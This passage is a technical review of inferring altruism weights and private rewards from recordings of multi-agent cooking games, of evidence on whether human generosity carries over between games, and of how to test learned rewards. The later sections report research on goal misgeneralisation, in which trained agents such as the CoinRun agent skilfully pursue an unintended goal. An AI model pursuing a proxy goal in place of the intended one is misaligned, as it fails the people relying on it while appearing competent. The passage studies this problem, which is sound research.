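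The theorem of Villin and Dimitrakakis covers n + 1 players who play in groups of n, and it requires the observer to see each player in two groups. These groups must differ enough to pass the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, applied to a change of partners instead of a change of kitchen. If every player meets this condition, the recordings determine all the altruism weights exactly and all the private rewards up to a constant. If only one player meets it, and the weights are known, that player's private reward can still shift by a different amount in each state, unless her weight is 0. Three groups can be enough to meet the condition, such as the three pairs that three people can form in a two-player kitchen.

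The proof assumes that partners who behave differently also collect different average rewards, which is usually but not always true. Two selfish partners, one who likes cooking and one who likes delivering, could in principle collect the same average reward in every state, and the weight of a player paired with them would then remain unknown. An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie is plausible among cooks who all want soup, and it would make the weight hard to estimate, so it is better to choose partners who want different things.

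The theorem also assumes that β is known and the same for everybody. An error in a shared β does not affect the weights, since halving β and doubling every private reward changes neither the players' behaviour nor λ. But differences in β between players can distort the weights. If a selfish partner is twice as careful as the observer assumes, her private reward will appear twice as large as it is, and the weight that others place on it will appear half as large.

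### Policies first, then rewards

The rank test is hard to apply to real recordings, especially when β is unknown, and researchers can't freely choose people who will pass it. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use a Bayesian method. It starts with a prior (a probability for each possible reward before seeing any data) and uses the recordings to update it to a posterior, which gives a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

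A direct version of the method calculates the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how probable it makes the recorded actions. This is slow, so the main method works in two stages. The first stage ignores rewards and draws a sample of policies for each group, favouring those that give the recorded actions a high probability. In states that the players rarely visited, the prior keeps the sampled policies close to choosing at random.

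The second stage looks for private rewards and altruism weights that make these policies sensible. For each candidate, it calculates every player's noisy best response, σᵢ, to the other players' sampled policies, and measures the gap between that response and the player's own sampled policy:

Δ = maxᵢ Σₛ KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ σᵢ(· | s))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The candidate's plausibility is its prior probability multiplied by a factor of exp(−cΔ) for each group, where c sets how strictly players are expected to respond well. Suppose a sampled policy shares 16 per cent of the time in one state, and the noisy best response under one candidate shares 26 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.029, so with c = 100 (an invented value) that candidate becomes about 18 times less plausible than one that predicts 16 per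 cent.

A player's private reward and weight are the same in every group she plays in, so a candidate must fit her behaviour with all her partners. The method doesn't require players to be exactly in equilibrium, because a small departure from equilibrium only makes a candidate somewhat less plausible. The prior on the weights is uniform between −5 and 5, and β has its own prior.

### Two earlier methods

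Villin and Dimitrakakis compared their method with two others that learn a reward for each player. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extends the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues to several players. Each player gets a separate classifier with a reward part and a shaping part. The probability of the players' joint actions is too hard to calculate, so Yu and colleagues replace it with the product of each player's probability of acting as recorded, given what the others did. They prove that this gives the right answer with enough data, if the demonstrators play the form of equilibrium that the method assumes.

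Yu and colleagues tested their method in three simple simulated worlds, using 200 demonstrations of 50 timesteps each from trained agents. In the first, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. The learned policies scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the demonstrators and −52.8 for a multi-agent version of GAIL. In the second, where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, the two methods scored almost the same. In the third, one agent tries to reach a target while an adversary tries to keep it away. The average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.69, against 0.45 for multi-agent GAIL. The method imitated well and recovered part of the reward, but Yu and colleagues did not test the learned rewards in a changed game. The reward term they learn can also depend on the player's action, which caused problems in the maze used by Fu and colleagues.

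Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, introduced MAMQL, a method that learns the long-run value of each player's actions to that player, averaged over the other players' likely actions. It then calculates the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action, without needing an adversarial classifier. They tested MAMQL in a gem-collecting game, *Overcooked* and a driving simulator, comparing it with behaviour cloning, two versions of an earlier inverse Q-learning method, and the method of Yu and colleagues.

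All the demonstrations came from trained agents. In the gem game, the researchers made the demonstrators easier to train by giving them extra reward for approaching purple gems. If that extra reward was not potential shaping, the demonstrators were pursuing something other than the game's score, which makes it harder to compare learned rewards with true ones.

Neither method originally separated altruism from private reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both to use the altruism-weight model, but both still learned from one group at a time.

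### Results in random games

Their main benchmark used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Each game drew its players from a pool of four, which allows four different groups, and each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 timesteps. The researchers drew the altruism weights at random, gave a reward of 1 to a random set of state-action pairs, and averaged the results over ten runs. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1 in the altruism weights. The paper multiplies the errors in private rewards by 1,000, and they are useful here only for comparing the methods.

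| Method | Groups watched | Error in altruism weights | Error in private rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Four | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Direct | Four | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| Two-stage | One | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| Direct | One | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL | One | 0.855 | 1.526 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | One | 3.313 | 1.555 |

Splitting the same number of recordings among four groups, instead of taking them all from one, cut the two-stage method's error in the weights to about a fifteenth. The two earlier methods did badly even though they were given the true β, and adversarial IRL estimated the weights less accurately than guessing would. The earlier methods used data from only one group, so the fairest comparison is with the one-group versions of the new methods, which still did better.

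The direct method's low error with one group is surprising because, in theory, one group leaves the weights undetermined. The prior probably supplied the missing information. The method assumes that private rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are mostly near a typical value, which rules out many combinations of weight and reward that would otherwise be possible. In a separate experiment, Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards almost flat, and their estimates of private rewards became no better than guessing. Nobody knows whether such a prior is right for human players.

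The direct method was also less reliable in four-player games, where it got worse with more recordings. The researchers suspect that equilibria are harder to fit to larger datasets. The direct method took about 6,200 seconds per run in the three-player games, compared with 384 for the two-stage method. In the four-player games, a pool of six players allowed 15 groups, and watching as few as five of these groups reduced the errors substantially. Adding groups eventually has a drawback, because each group then gets fewer recordings.

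### Three chefs who don't help one another

The experiment with three chefs tests whether the inferred rewards can produce behaviour that never appeared in the demonstrations. The kitchen is a simplified *Overcooked* with 3,420 states. Two chefs at a time make tomato soup, and they can pass ingredients across a table or block each other's way to the pot. The first chef gets a private reward of 1 for delivering soup, the third for cooking it, and the second for both. Their altruism weights are random values between −0.25 and 0, so every chef is either selfish or slightly hostile.

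The experiment worked as follows:

1. Record 1,000 games of 1,000 timesteps, either all from the first and second chefs or divided among the three possible pairs.
2. Infer each chef's private reward, r̂, and altruism weight.
3. Discard the inferred weight and choose a new one, λ_AI, between −8 and 8.
4. Replace one chef in the first pair with an AI agent. If it replaces the first chef, it maximises r̂₁ + λ_AI r̂₂.
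5. Let the remaining chef pursue her own true reward selfishly, and measure how much of it she gets.
6. Compare the result with that of an ideal agent which uses the true private rewards and the same λ_AI.

Behaviour cloning, which has no altruism weight to adjust, served as a baseline. The table gives the errors over five runs. The last column gives the error in the remaining chef's reward compared with what she would get working with the ideal agent, averaged over all values of λ_AI.

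| Method | Altruism weights | Private rewards | Agent's policy | Other chef's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Two-stage, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, the agent behaved almost exactly as the ideal agent would across the whole range of weights, although no chef in the recordings had ever been generous. With one pair, the error in the other chef's reward was 13 times as large. Copying had a smaller policy error than MAMQL or the one-pair version, but it was the worst for the other chef because it reproduced mildly hostile behaviour fairly closely.

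The method estimates the weights less precisely than the table suggests. If random guessing means picking a weight uniformly between −5 and 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, which is as large as the whole range of the chefs' weights. The gap between the two cultural groups' values in the kitchen study was only 0.19. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can recover private rewards from varied pairs, but weak evidence that it could detect such a small difference in altruism.

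### How a kinder agent can do harm

In MAMQL's results, a higher λ_AI did not help the other chef and sometimes harmed her. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to a failure to separate altruism from self-interest.

For example, suppose the second chef wants to deliver soup but slightly dislikes seeing the first chef do well, so she sometimes leaves the pot empty when filling it would help him. A method that cannot tell spite from her own tastes may infer that she likes an empty pot, and give her a private reward of 0.1 for each timestep the pot is empty. An AI agent then replaces the first chef and gives some weight to her inferred reward. Over 40 timesteps, that reward is 2 if the agent helps her deliver two soups and 4 if the pot stays empty. An agent with a low weight mostly pursues its own reward and may cook anyway, but one with a high weight keeps the pot empty, and she delivers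 nothing.

Such an error could be invisible in the original game. The spite and the supposed taste lead to the same actions there, so the mixed reward reproduces the old pair's behaviour. The error causes harm only when somebody changes the altruism weight and leaves the rest of the reward as it was. A tester who wants to use an inferred altruism weight in a new agent should therefore check that raising it also raises the partner's actual reward, not just the inferred one.

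### From simulated chefs to people

All the players in these experiments were simulated, and their choices followed the noisy equilibrium exactly. The two-stage method doesn't require this, but Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their gap measures capture human irrationality. It is also hard to tell how erratic the simulated chefs were. The paper gives β = 0.05 for the kitchen, which under its formula makes an action worth 1 more than another only about 5 per cent more likely to be chosen. But the paper also says that a prior favouring small values of β suits confident players, so the experiments may have used 1/β in place of β.

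The recordings covered a million timesteps from three chefs, while in Round 1 of the kitchen study 300 players each played for one minute. The second chef in the kitchen study was a program, which has no private reward for a player to care about. Applying the model there would mean guessing what reward players thought the program had. A better design would put people in groups of three and rotate them through pairs, with each pair playing for longer than a minute.

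The games were also small, and the method was given their transition functions. The kitchen was the largest that fitted in the graphics processor's memory. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to infer a separate reward for each player from recordings of games with continuous states, without being given the transition function. This could help with larger kitchens, but altruism and private reward could still be traded against each other in a larger game, so the players would still need to change partners.

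Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for people. It assumes that players know one another's private rewards, which is reasonable for colleagues but not for strangers who meet online for a minute. Players who are still learning what a partner wants will change their behaviour as they learn, and the method may wrongly attribute this to a change in how they value things. The model also assumes that a player gives every partner the same weight. Suppose a player gives a weight of 0.27 to a partner who has helped her and 0 to one who hasn't, and both partners gain equally from an onion. No single weight fits both pairs, so the method must infer a compromise or attribute the difference to a private taste. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting the weight depend on what has happened earlier in the game. That would fit such a player better, but more explanations would then fit the same recordings,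 so the method would need more partners and longer games.

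## Whether people's own altruism carries over between games

Players whose generosity depends on past help are also a problem for the transfer test, which assumes that they have an altruistic tendency stable enough to carry over to a new game. The kitchen study provides a first check of this assumption because everyone played the same round twice.

### Rounds 2 and 3 in the kitchen

After Round 1, Oliveira and colleagues moved every participant to the right side of the kitchen, where the walk to the onion store is long. A program played the left side. For a random half of the participants it left onions on the bridge, and for the other half it never shared. In Round 3 everybody returned to the left side and played the same game as in Round 1.

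Players who had received help shared much more in Round 3 than in Round 1 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001), while players who had received none shared about as much as before (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). The researchers call the rise "an increase of two times more", which could mean that sharing doubled or tripled, but doubling fits their other figures better. Players shared about 0.18 onions per soup on average in Round 1, and the reported effect size for Rounds 1 and 3 (Cohen's d = 0.28) corresponds to a rise of roughly 0.07. If that effect size covers all the players and only the helped half changed, the helped players' sharing rose by about 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.10 between the cultural groups in Round 1.

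If the changes were equally noisy in both halves, the F statistics imply that the halves are about three standard errors apart, so they probably do differ. A significant change in only one half wouldn't by itself be enough to show this.

Both groups had played the poorer side, so that experience alone can't explain why the helped players became more generous. The players who had to fetch every onion themselves had the most reason to sympathise with the other chef, but they didn't become more generous. The helped players may have felt grateful, decided that sharing was normal in this game, or learned what the bridge was for. The recordings don't show which of these explanations is right.

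A reward fitted to Round 1 predicts no change in either half, because none of its 18 inputs records what happened a minute earlier. In the toy model, the value of sharing must rise from 0.27 to 0.67 to double the sharing rate from 16 to 32 per cent, if choice sharpness stays the same. The reward therefore misses a large change in behaviour before anybody has moved a counter.

Latino players still tended to share more, but the difference was statistically significant only in Round 1, which supplied the demonstrations. The difference may have persisted, since help had made the players' behaviour more varied and a gap of the same size would have been harder to detect. But the evidence that the two cultural groups value sharing differently comes from one minute of play per person.

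### Signs of a stable disposition

Experimental economists have studied the same question with short games played for money. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and divides among the group. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

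Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) reported that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others. They called this general willingness to pay a cost to help others a "cooperative phenotype". Their participants were Americans recruited through an online marketplace. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The Norwegians came from a representative national panel and played in two waves about four months apart.

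| Country | Games compared | Players | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Dictator and public goods, same wave | 605 | 0.22 |
| Norway | Dictator, then dictator with punishment | 902 | 0.25 |
| Norway | Public goods, then prisoner's dilemma | 456 | 0.13 |
| Norway | Dictator, then prisoner's dilemma | 915 | 0.05 |
| United States | Dictator and public goods | 582 | 0.31 |
| Austria | Dictator and public goods | 320 | 0.13 |
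| Sweden | Dictator and public goods | 199 | 0.12 |

All the correlations are positive but small. A correlation of 0.22 means that giving in one game accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in the other. This is partly because each person made only one decision per game, and a single decision is a noisy measure of character. The two Norwegian dictator games support this explanation, because they correlated at only 0.25 despite being nearly the same. The difference was that players in the later game could afterwards reduce the payoff of whoever had kept the most. People seem to vary almost as much from one occasion to the next as from one game to another.

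Differences between groups were more stable. Reigstad and colleagues classed Norwegians as defectors if they gave nothing in either first-wave game, and as super-cooperators if they gave everything in both. Four months later, average cooperation was about 30 per cent among the defectors, 50 per cent among those in between and 60 per cent among the super-cooperators. In the earlier American data, the figures were 21, 50 and 60 per cent.

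The researchers also gave each person a stability score, which is 1 minus the difference between that person's average decisions in the two waves. In the combined Norwegian and American data, 70.8 per cent scored above 0.67, the researchers' threshold for high stability. If everyone chose at random, with every share from nothing to everything equally likely, about 55 per cent would score above 0.67 with one decision per wave, and about 74 per cent with two decisions averaged in each wave. The score is therefore much weaker evidence of stability than the comparison of defectors and cooperators.

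Two other studies also found some consistency. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, the same people made decisions in ten situations involving, for example, generosity, trust and willingness to punish, and tended to behave consistently across them. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues spread several games over more than a year and concluded that people's preferences about how to divide money have a component that is stable across games and over time. Preferences with a stable component can still vary, but that component may be enough for a reward learned in one game to predict some behaviour in another.

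### Predicting one game from another

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, came closer to a transfer test. They estimated people's preferences from one kind of choice, held the estimates fixed and used them to predict decisions in games of a different kind. Their 174 participants, all Swiss university students, chose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money with another person. The model gives each option a value,

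U = (1 − g) × own payoff + g × other's payoff

and assumes that people pick the better option more often as the gap in value grows, as the toy model does. The weight g can differ according to whether the player is ahead of the other person or behind, and whether the other person has just been kind or unkind. The ratio g/(1 − g) is the altruism weight as defined earlier, and it equals what the player would pay to give the other person $1.

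The researchers let the data sort the students into types, and three types described them best.

| Type | Share of students | Pays to give $1 when ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | nothing significant | pays 78 cents to *remove* $1 |

Of the 160 students who attended both sessions, 76 per cent fell into the same type each time. With types of these sizes, about 42 per cent would do so by chance alone.

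The students then played ten trust games. If the first player trusted, the second could keep 1,200 points and leave the first with nothing, or give the first player 900 points at a cost that ranged from 0 to 900. Personality, cognitive and demographic measures explained 5.9 per cent of the variance in whether second players honoured the trust. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9 per cent. In two further games, where players could pay to reward or punish what another person had done, adding the predictions raised the figure from 3.5 to 26.7 per cent.

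These are the best results for transfer with human players in this section, but they overstate the method's success for two reasons. First, the model's predictions change when trustworthiness becomes more expensive, while personality and age stay the same. Some of the gain therefore comes from people giving less when giving costs more, which a selfish player who makes mistakes would also do. Second, the researchers let a regression rescale the predictions before measuring how much they explained. A predicted rise of 10 percentage points in trustworthiness went with an actual rise of about 6, so the unadjusted predictions were too extreme.

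Estimating preferences separately for each of the 160 students explained only slightly more of the variance in the trust games than sorting them into a few types, 37.4 per cent compared with 34.9. This favours fitting a few shared rewards over one noisy reward per player. The types were based on the students' choices and did not correlate with the demographic or psychological measures. If the same were true of kitchen players, it would be better to group them by how they play than by culture when learning rewards. But Swiss students of similar age and education may vary too little to show whether background predicts type.

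The model failed when an action was obviously kind or hostile. It predicted that students averse to being behind would never honour trust, but they often did when the cost was low or moderate. It also predicted that neither altruistic type would punish anybody, yet both punished players who had chosen an unkind split. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that future models should measure how kind an action seems to the person affected by it. The behaviour of the players who were helped in the kitchen game seems to support this.

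The difference in altruism between players who are ahead and those who are behind matters for the choice of variants. The player on the left side of the kitchen has the better position, so she will usually be ahead. Suppose a strongly altruistic player has an altruism weight of 0.86 when ahead and 0.19 when behind, as in the table, and each onion is worth 1 to her partner. In the toy model, with β = 9.05, she would share 42 per cent of her onions when ahead and 14 per cent when behind. A variant that moves the nearby onion store to the other chef could therefore cut her sharing by two-thirds, even though her preferences haven't changed. The fitted reward couldn't predict this because it ignores both scores.

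### Groups that match and individuals who don't

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had 72 students play four different games once each, and analysed the 61 whose choices gave clear estimates. They tested a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Its envy parameter measures how much a person minds having less than somebody else, and its guilt parameter measures how much she minds having more.

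The researchers estimated each student's guilt parameter from a list of choices between £20 for oneself with nothing for the other person, and an equal amount for both. The average student switched to the equal split at about £11 each. A student who is indifferent at that point has a guilt parameter of 0.45, because 20 − 0.45 × 20 = 11. Suppose she then plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player has already cooperated. Defecting earns her £17 and leaves the other with £7, which is worth 17 − 0.45 × 10 = £12.50 to her. Cooperating gives both £14, so the model predicts that she will cooperate. The researchers estimated envy from the lowest offer each student would accept in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses.

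These parameters predicted the behaviour of the whole sample fairly well but often failed for individuals. In one case, the model had some success with individuals but not with the overall distribution of choices. A model can easily be right about a group without being right about its members. If 40 out of 100 people cooperate in each of two games, a model that predicts 40 per cent for both is right about the group, even if the cooperators are mostly different people each time.

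A sample of 61 is too small to rule out a modest link. A correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant in a sample that size, and most of those that Reigstad and colleagues found were smaller. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that individual altruism carries over weakly between games. These findings are less of a threat to the claims of Oliveira and colleagues, which are about group averages. But matching a group's average in a new kitchen is not evidence that its members' individual altruism carried over.

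### The same stakes in a different setting

Small changes to the options can also alter how much people give. Bruhin and colleagues cite an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller (2001), in which proposers in an ultimatum game chose between two splits. When the options were 10 each, or 17 for the proposer and 3 for the other player, 71 per cent chose the equal split. When the experimenters replaced the equal split with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the other player, 33 per cent chose the new split.

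A constant altruism weight can't easily explain this. Compared with the lopsided offer, the fairer option gives the proposer 7 less and the other player 7 more in the first version, and 8 less and 8 more in the second. A proposer with a constant weight should therefore choose it in both versions if the weight is above 1 and in neither if it is below 1. Proposers might have feared rejection, but the lopsided offer was identical in both versions. More probably, many of them valued equality itself or disliked ending up behind. A reward with an input for equal scores could capture this. The result shows that a single weight on the other player's benefit leaves something out, but people may still have stable preferences.

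The economists John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found that people in dictator games gave less once the experimenter allowed them to take money from the other person. This is hard to accommodate in the maximum-entropy model, where a new option reduces the probability of every existing option by the same factor. If a player shares 16 per cent of her onions and cooks 84 per cent, and a new option to steal from the other chef's pot attracts 20 per cent of her choices, sharing should fall to about 13 per cent and cooking to 67 per cent, with the ratio between them unchanged. If sharing falls further, the chance to steal has changed what sharing means to her.

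How a game is described also affects how people play it. Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Cronk (2007), who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when he presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The equivalent in the kitchen game would be to change how the tutorial describes the bridge while keeping the layout and rules the same. The new description might also affect one cultural group more than another, which could change the order of the groups as well as their sharing rates, whereas the fitted reward would predict no change in either.

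### From games to ordinary life

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared people's behaviour in several laboratory games with their behaviour in real situations and with what they said they had done in the past. According to the London School of Economics' account, *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, only one of the 40 correlations between games and real situations was statistically significant, fewer than the two expected by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

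Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also combined the results of earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14, with about 40 per cent of the reported correlations significant. These results are more encouraging than those of their own experiment, but earlier studies may have left out correlations that weren't significant. To avoid this problem, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez published all of theirs.

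An altered kitchen is much closer to the original than a real request for help is to a dictator game, so this evidence is of little help in judging whether a learned reward still works after the onion store is moved. It is more relevant to the hope that values learned in a cooking game could guide an agent elsewhere. If people's choices in a game hardly predict what they do outside it, a reward that matches those choices exactly can't be expected to predict it any better.

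### What to ask of a faithful reward

When an agent is judged by what the same people do in a variant of the game, any changes in their generosity are part of the right answer. An agent that shares equally whether or not its partner has helped it, and whether it is winning or losing, is more consistent than most of the people it learned from. A tester who counts constant altruism as success would mark this agent correct in the very cases where it behaves differently from the players.

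The tester first needs to know how consistent players are when nothing changes. The players who received no help in Round 2 played the same side of the same kitchen twice, and their average sharing hardly changed. The published data should be enough to calculate the correlation between each player's sharing in Rounds 1 and 3, which would show how much of it is a lasting trait and how much is noise. If the correlation is as low as in the Norwegian dictator games, it is nearly hopeless to predict individuals in a new kitchen from a single round, and the test should focus on groups or record people for longer. If the average is stable, it would also be reasonable to have the same people play the original and a variant, as long as nobody helps them in between.

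A frozen reward gives each situation a fixed value, but the level of altruism can still vary if the description of the situation includes the difference in scores or how many onions the player has received so far. The same reward then yields more sharing after help and less when the player is behind. Learning such a reward requires demonstrations from both conditions. Nobody in Round 1 had yet played a round in which the other chef gave them onions, so those recordings can't show how much past help matters. The roughly 150 helped players in Round 3 could supply the missing examples.

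Extra inputs also make it easier to explain away a failure, since almost any change in behaviour can be blamed on some feature of the context that the reward lacked. The tester should therefore choose the inputs before seeing how people play the variants, and should remove the record of past help if it doesn't improve predictions for new players.

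## What a pass or a failure shows about the learned reward

Suppose a tester freezes the learned reward, uses it to derive an agent's decisions in a new kitchen, and finds that the agent shares as often as new players from the same group. An agent with the players' values would share this often, but an agent without those values could too.

### How a value differs from a habit

A player who cares about the other chef weighs the effort of giving him an onion against how much it helps him, so she should share more when the bridge is close and less when he has an onion store beside his own stove. A player who uses the bridge only out of habit has no reason to make either change.

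The tester should compare how sharing changes between kitchens as well as the sharing rates themselves. Suppose people share 16 per cent of their onions in the original kitchen, 26 per cent when the bridge is closer and 12 per cent when it is further away. An agent that shares 18 per cent in all three kitchens matches people's average but doesn't respond to the bridge's distance as they do. The tester should also compare how sharing changes with the other chef's need. The reward doesn't require an input for need, because a re-optimised agent can learn that giving onions to a well-supplied chef rarely changes whether he is holding one.

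Changing how players help each other provides better evidence. For example, a new kitchen could have no bridge, but a gate on the other chef's route that stays open only while the player stands on a certain square. A reward for the other chef having an onion gives an agent a reason to hold the gate open, but a reward for onions on the bridge doesn't. If the group that shared more on the bridge also holds the gate open more, and agents with that group's reward do too, a habit of carrying onions to one square can't explain the result.

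The tester can also keep an action the same and change its effect. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that the same behaviour can come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate. If an onion on the bridge blocked the other chef's only way to deliver soup, a helpful player would stop leaving onions there. But the agent is still judged against what people do, so if most players go on putting onions on the blocked bridge, an agent that stops fails the test, even though it is more helpful than the people it learned from.

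### Other ways to pass

A policy that copies players can pass most of these tests if its features carry over between kitchens and it learned from recordings in several of them. To rule this out, the tester needs a kitchen where helping requires a sequence of moves that nobody demonstrated, such as fetching a key to unlock the bridge. The policy has no example of this to copy, but an agent re-optimised for the learned reward in that kitchen can work out that it needs the key.

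A learned reward may also pass largely because of the features the designer chose. Oliveira and colleagues included an input for an onion on the bridge because they judged it useful for the task. Any sufficiently large positive value for this input makes an agent share when it gives up little by sharing. The tester can check how much the features contribute by giving them random values, re-optimising the agent each time and counting how many of these random rewards pass. If a faithful reward would pass nine times out of ten and a random one four times out of ten, a pass multiplies the odds that the learned reward is faithful, rather than no better than random, by only 2.25. If random rewards pass one time in twenty, a pass multiplies those odds by 18.

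The published result for the six altered kitchens looks weak by this measure. Two random rewards would come out in the expected order half the time, and the six kitchens amount to little more than one test, so the result can do little more than double the odds.

### Inspecting the reward itself

A wrong reward may also lead to the right decisions in every kitchen the tester builds. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* shows how this can happen and how to look for it. In one of its simulated worlds, a goal block appeared at random in one of two corners, and an agent received a reward of 1 for moving onto it. The researchers trained a network directly on the true reward, which is much easier than inferring a reward from behaviour.

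The researchers then used gradient saliency to calculate how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The output depended almost entirely on the picture after the move, although the network was supposed to find the goal in the picture before the move and check whether the agent covered it afterwards. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to give 1 if no goal block was visible in the second picture and 0 otherwise. This rule works in the original world because an agent standing on the goal hides it.

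They tested the guess with pictures that could not occur in the original world. With the goal removed, the network gave a reward of almost 1. With a second goal added, it gave almost 0 even when the agent had reached one of the two, and with many goals it gave a large negative number. Policies trained on this reward still did well in a world with two goals, probably because covering either goal leaves fewer visible. The same reward would fail in a world with an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

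A network trained on the kitchen traces could learn a similar shortcut. Every trace ends when the player puts an onion down, so the network could reward empty hands. This would make no difference in a kitchen where the pot and the bridge are the only places to leave an onion. But if a new kitchen had a spare counter beside the store, an agent with this reward might drop its onions there.

The kitchen reward would be easier to inspect than a network that reads pictures, because it has only 18 inputs. The tester could take a recorded situation, change only whether the other chef has an onion, and see how the reward changes. Repeating this with the player on each square would show whether the effect depends on where the player is standing, which would be odd for a reward that reflects concern for the other chef.

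However, these methods can't predict whether a reward will transfer. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs without changing any decisions, while swapping the values of the best and second-best situations changes the outputs only slightly but alters the policy. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a learned reward network had come to rely on the on-screen score, and its output became much noisier when researchers removed it. A policy trained on that network's reward in the game still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

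A simpler reward, such as a decision tree, is easier to read. But *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that such rewards can perform worse, which is a reason to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. A tester can inspect the learned reward for suspicious features, then build a kitchen in which relying on any of them would cause a visible mistake.

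### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Research on trained agents gives another reason to doubt a pass. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A well-known example comes from *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

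The same game shows how a count of successes can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, which could be mistaken for a partial pass, but it was mostly picking up coins that lay in its way. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

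In *CoinRun*, the agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, so the reward was correct and the fault was in the policy. In a transfer test, the learned reward may also be wrong, because recordings of people collecting coins at the right-hand end would fit a reward for reaching the end just as well. Re-optimising in the variant protects against a wrong policy, since an agent rewarded only for the coin has to find it in its new position to earn anything, but it doesn't protect against a wrong reward.

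Varying the training levels helps with both. The 2021 study found that agents went wrong less often when the coin's position varied more often in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Recording people in a few kitchens with the bridge moved by one or two squares might therefore remove much of the ambiguity. However, a few thousand human traces provide far less training data than these agents had.

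More recent work examines when the problem can be prevented or predicted. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that it can occur when training roughly maximises the average reward, but not when training roughly minimises the worst regret. A rare level where the two goals call for different behaviour barely affects the average but can determine the worst case. In simulated grid worlds, methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust than random variation, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for settings where two goals produce the same behaviour, and proves that training in such settings may lead to the wrong goal.

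In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined which goals agents pursue when their training is consistent with more than one. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one it reached first. From these choices they fitted a score for each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting.

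The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were fairly consistent, although nothing in their training had required this. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history using a model with a few hidden variables. An agent in a transfer test can therefore behave consistently across several kitchens and still have a goal that nobody intended.

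Agents built on language models can also be distracted while succeeding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one such agent always collected a key when it needed one to reach its goal, but that goal-like objects with no purpose also influenced its behaviour. A tester could include a similar decoy, such as a second bridge that leads nowhere, and compare how often agents and people leave onions on it.

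### Finding the cause of a failure

When the agent's decisions don't match the players', the tester should first confirm that the optimiser works on a hand-written reward, and that the players haven't become more or less generous for a reason the reward can't represent. The remaining causes tend to produce different signs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People share far more than predicted when the bridge is hard to miss | Some players in the original kitchen never considered sharing | Point out the bridge to half the players in the original kitchen |
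| The prediction overstates or understates the effect of every change in cost | The wrong choice sharpness, β | Estimate β from choices that don't involve sharing |
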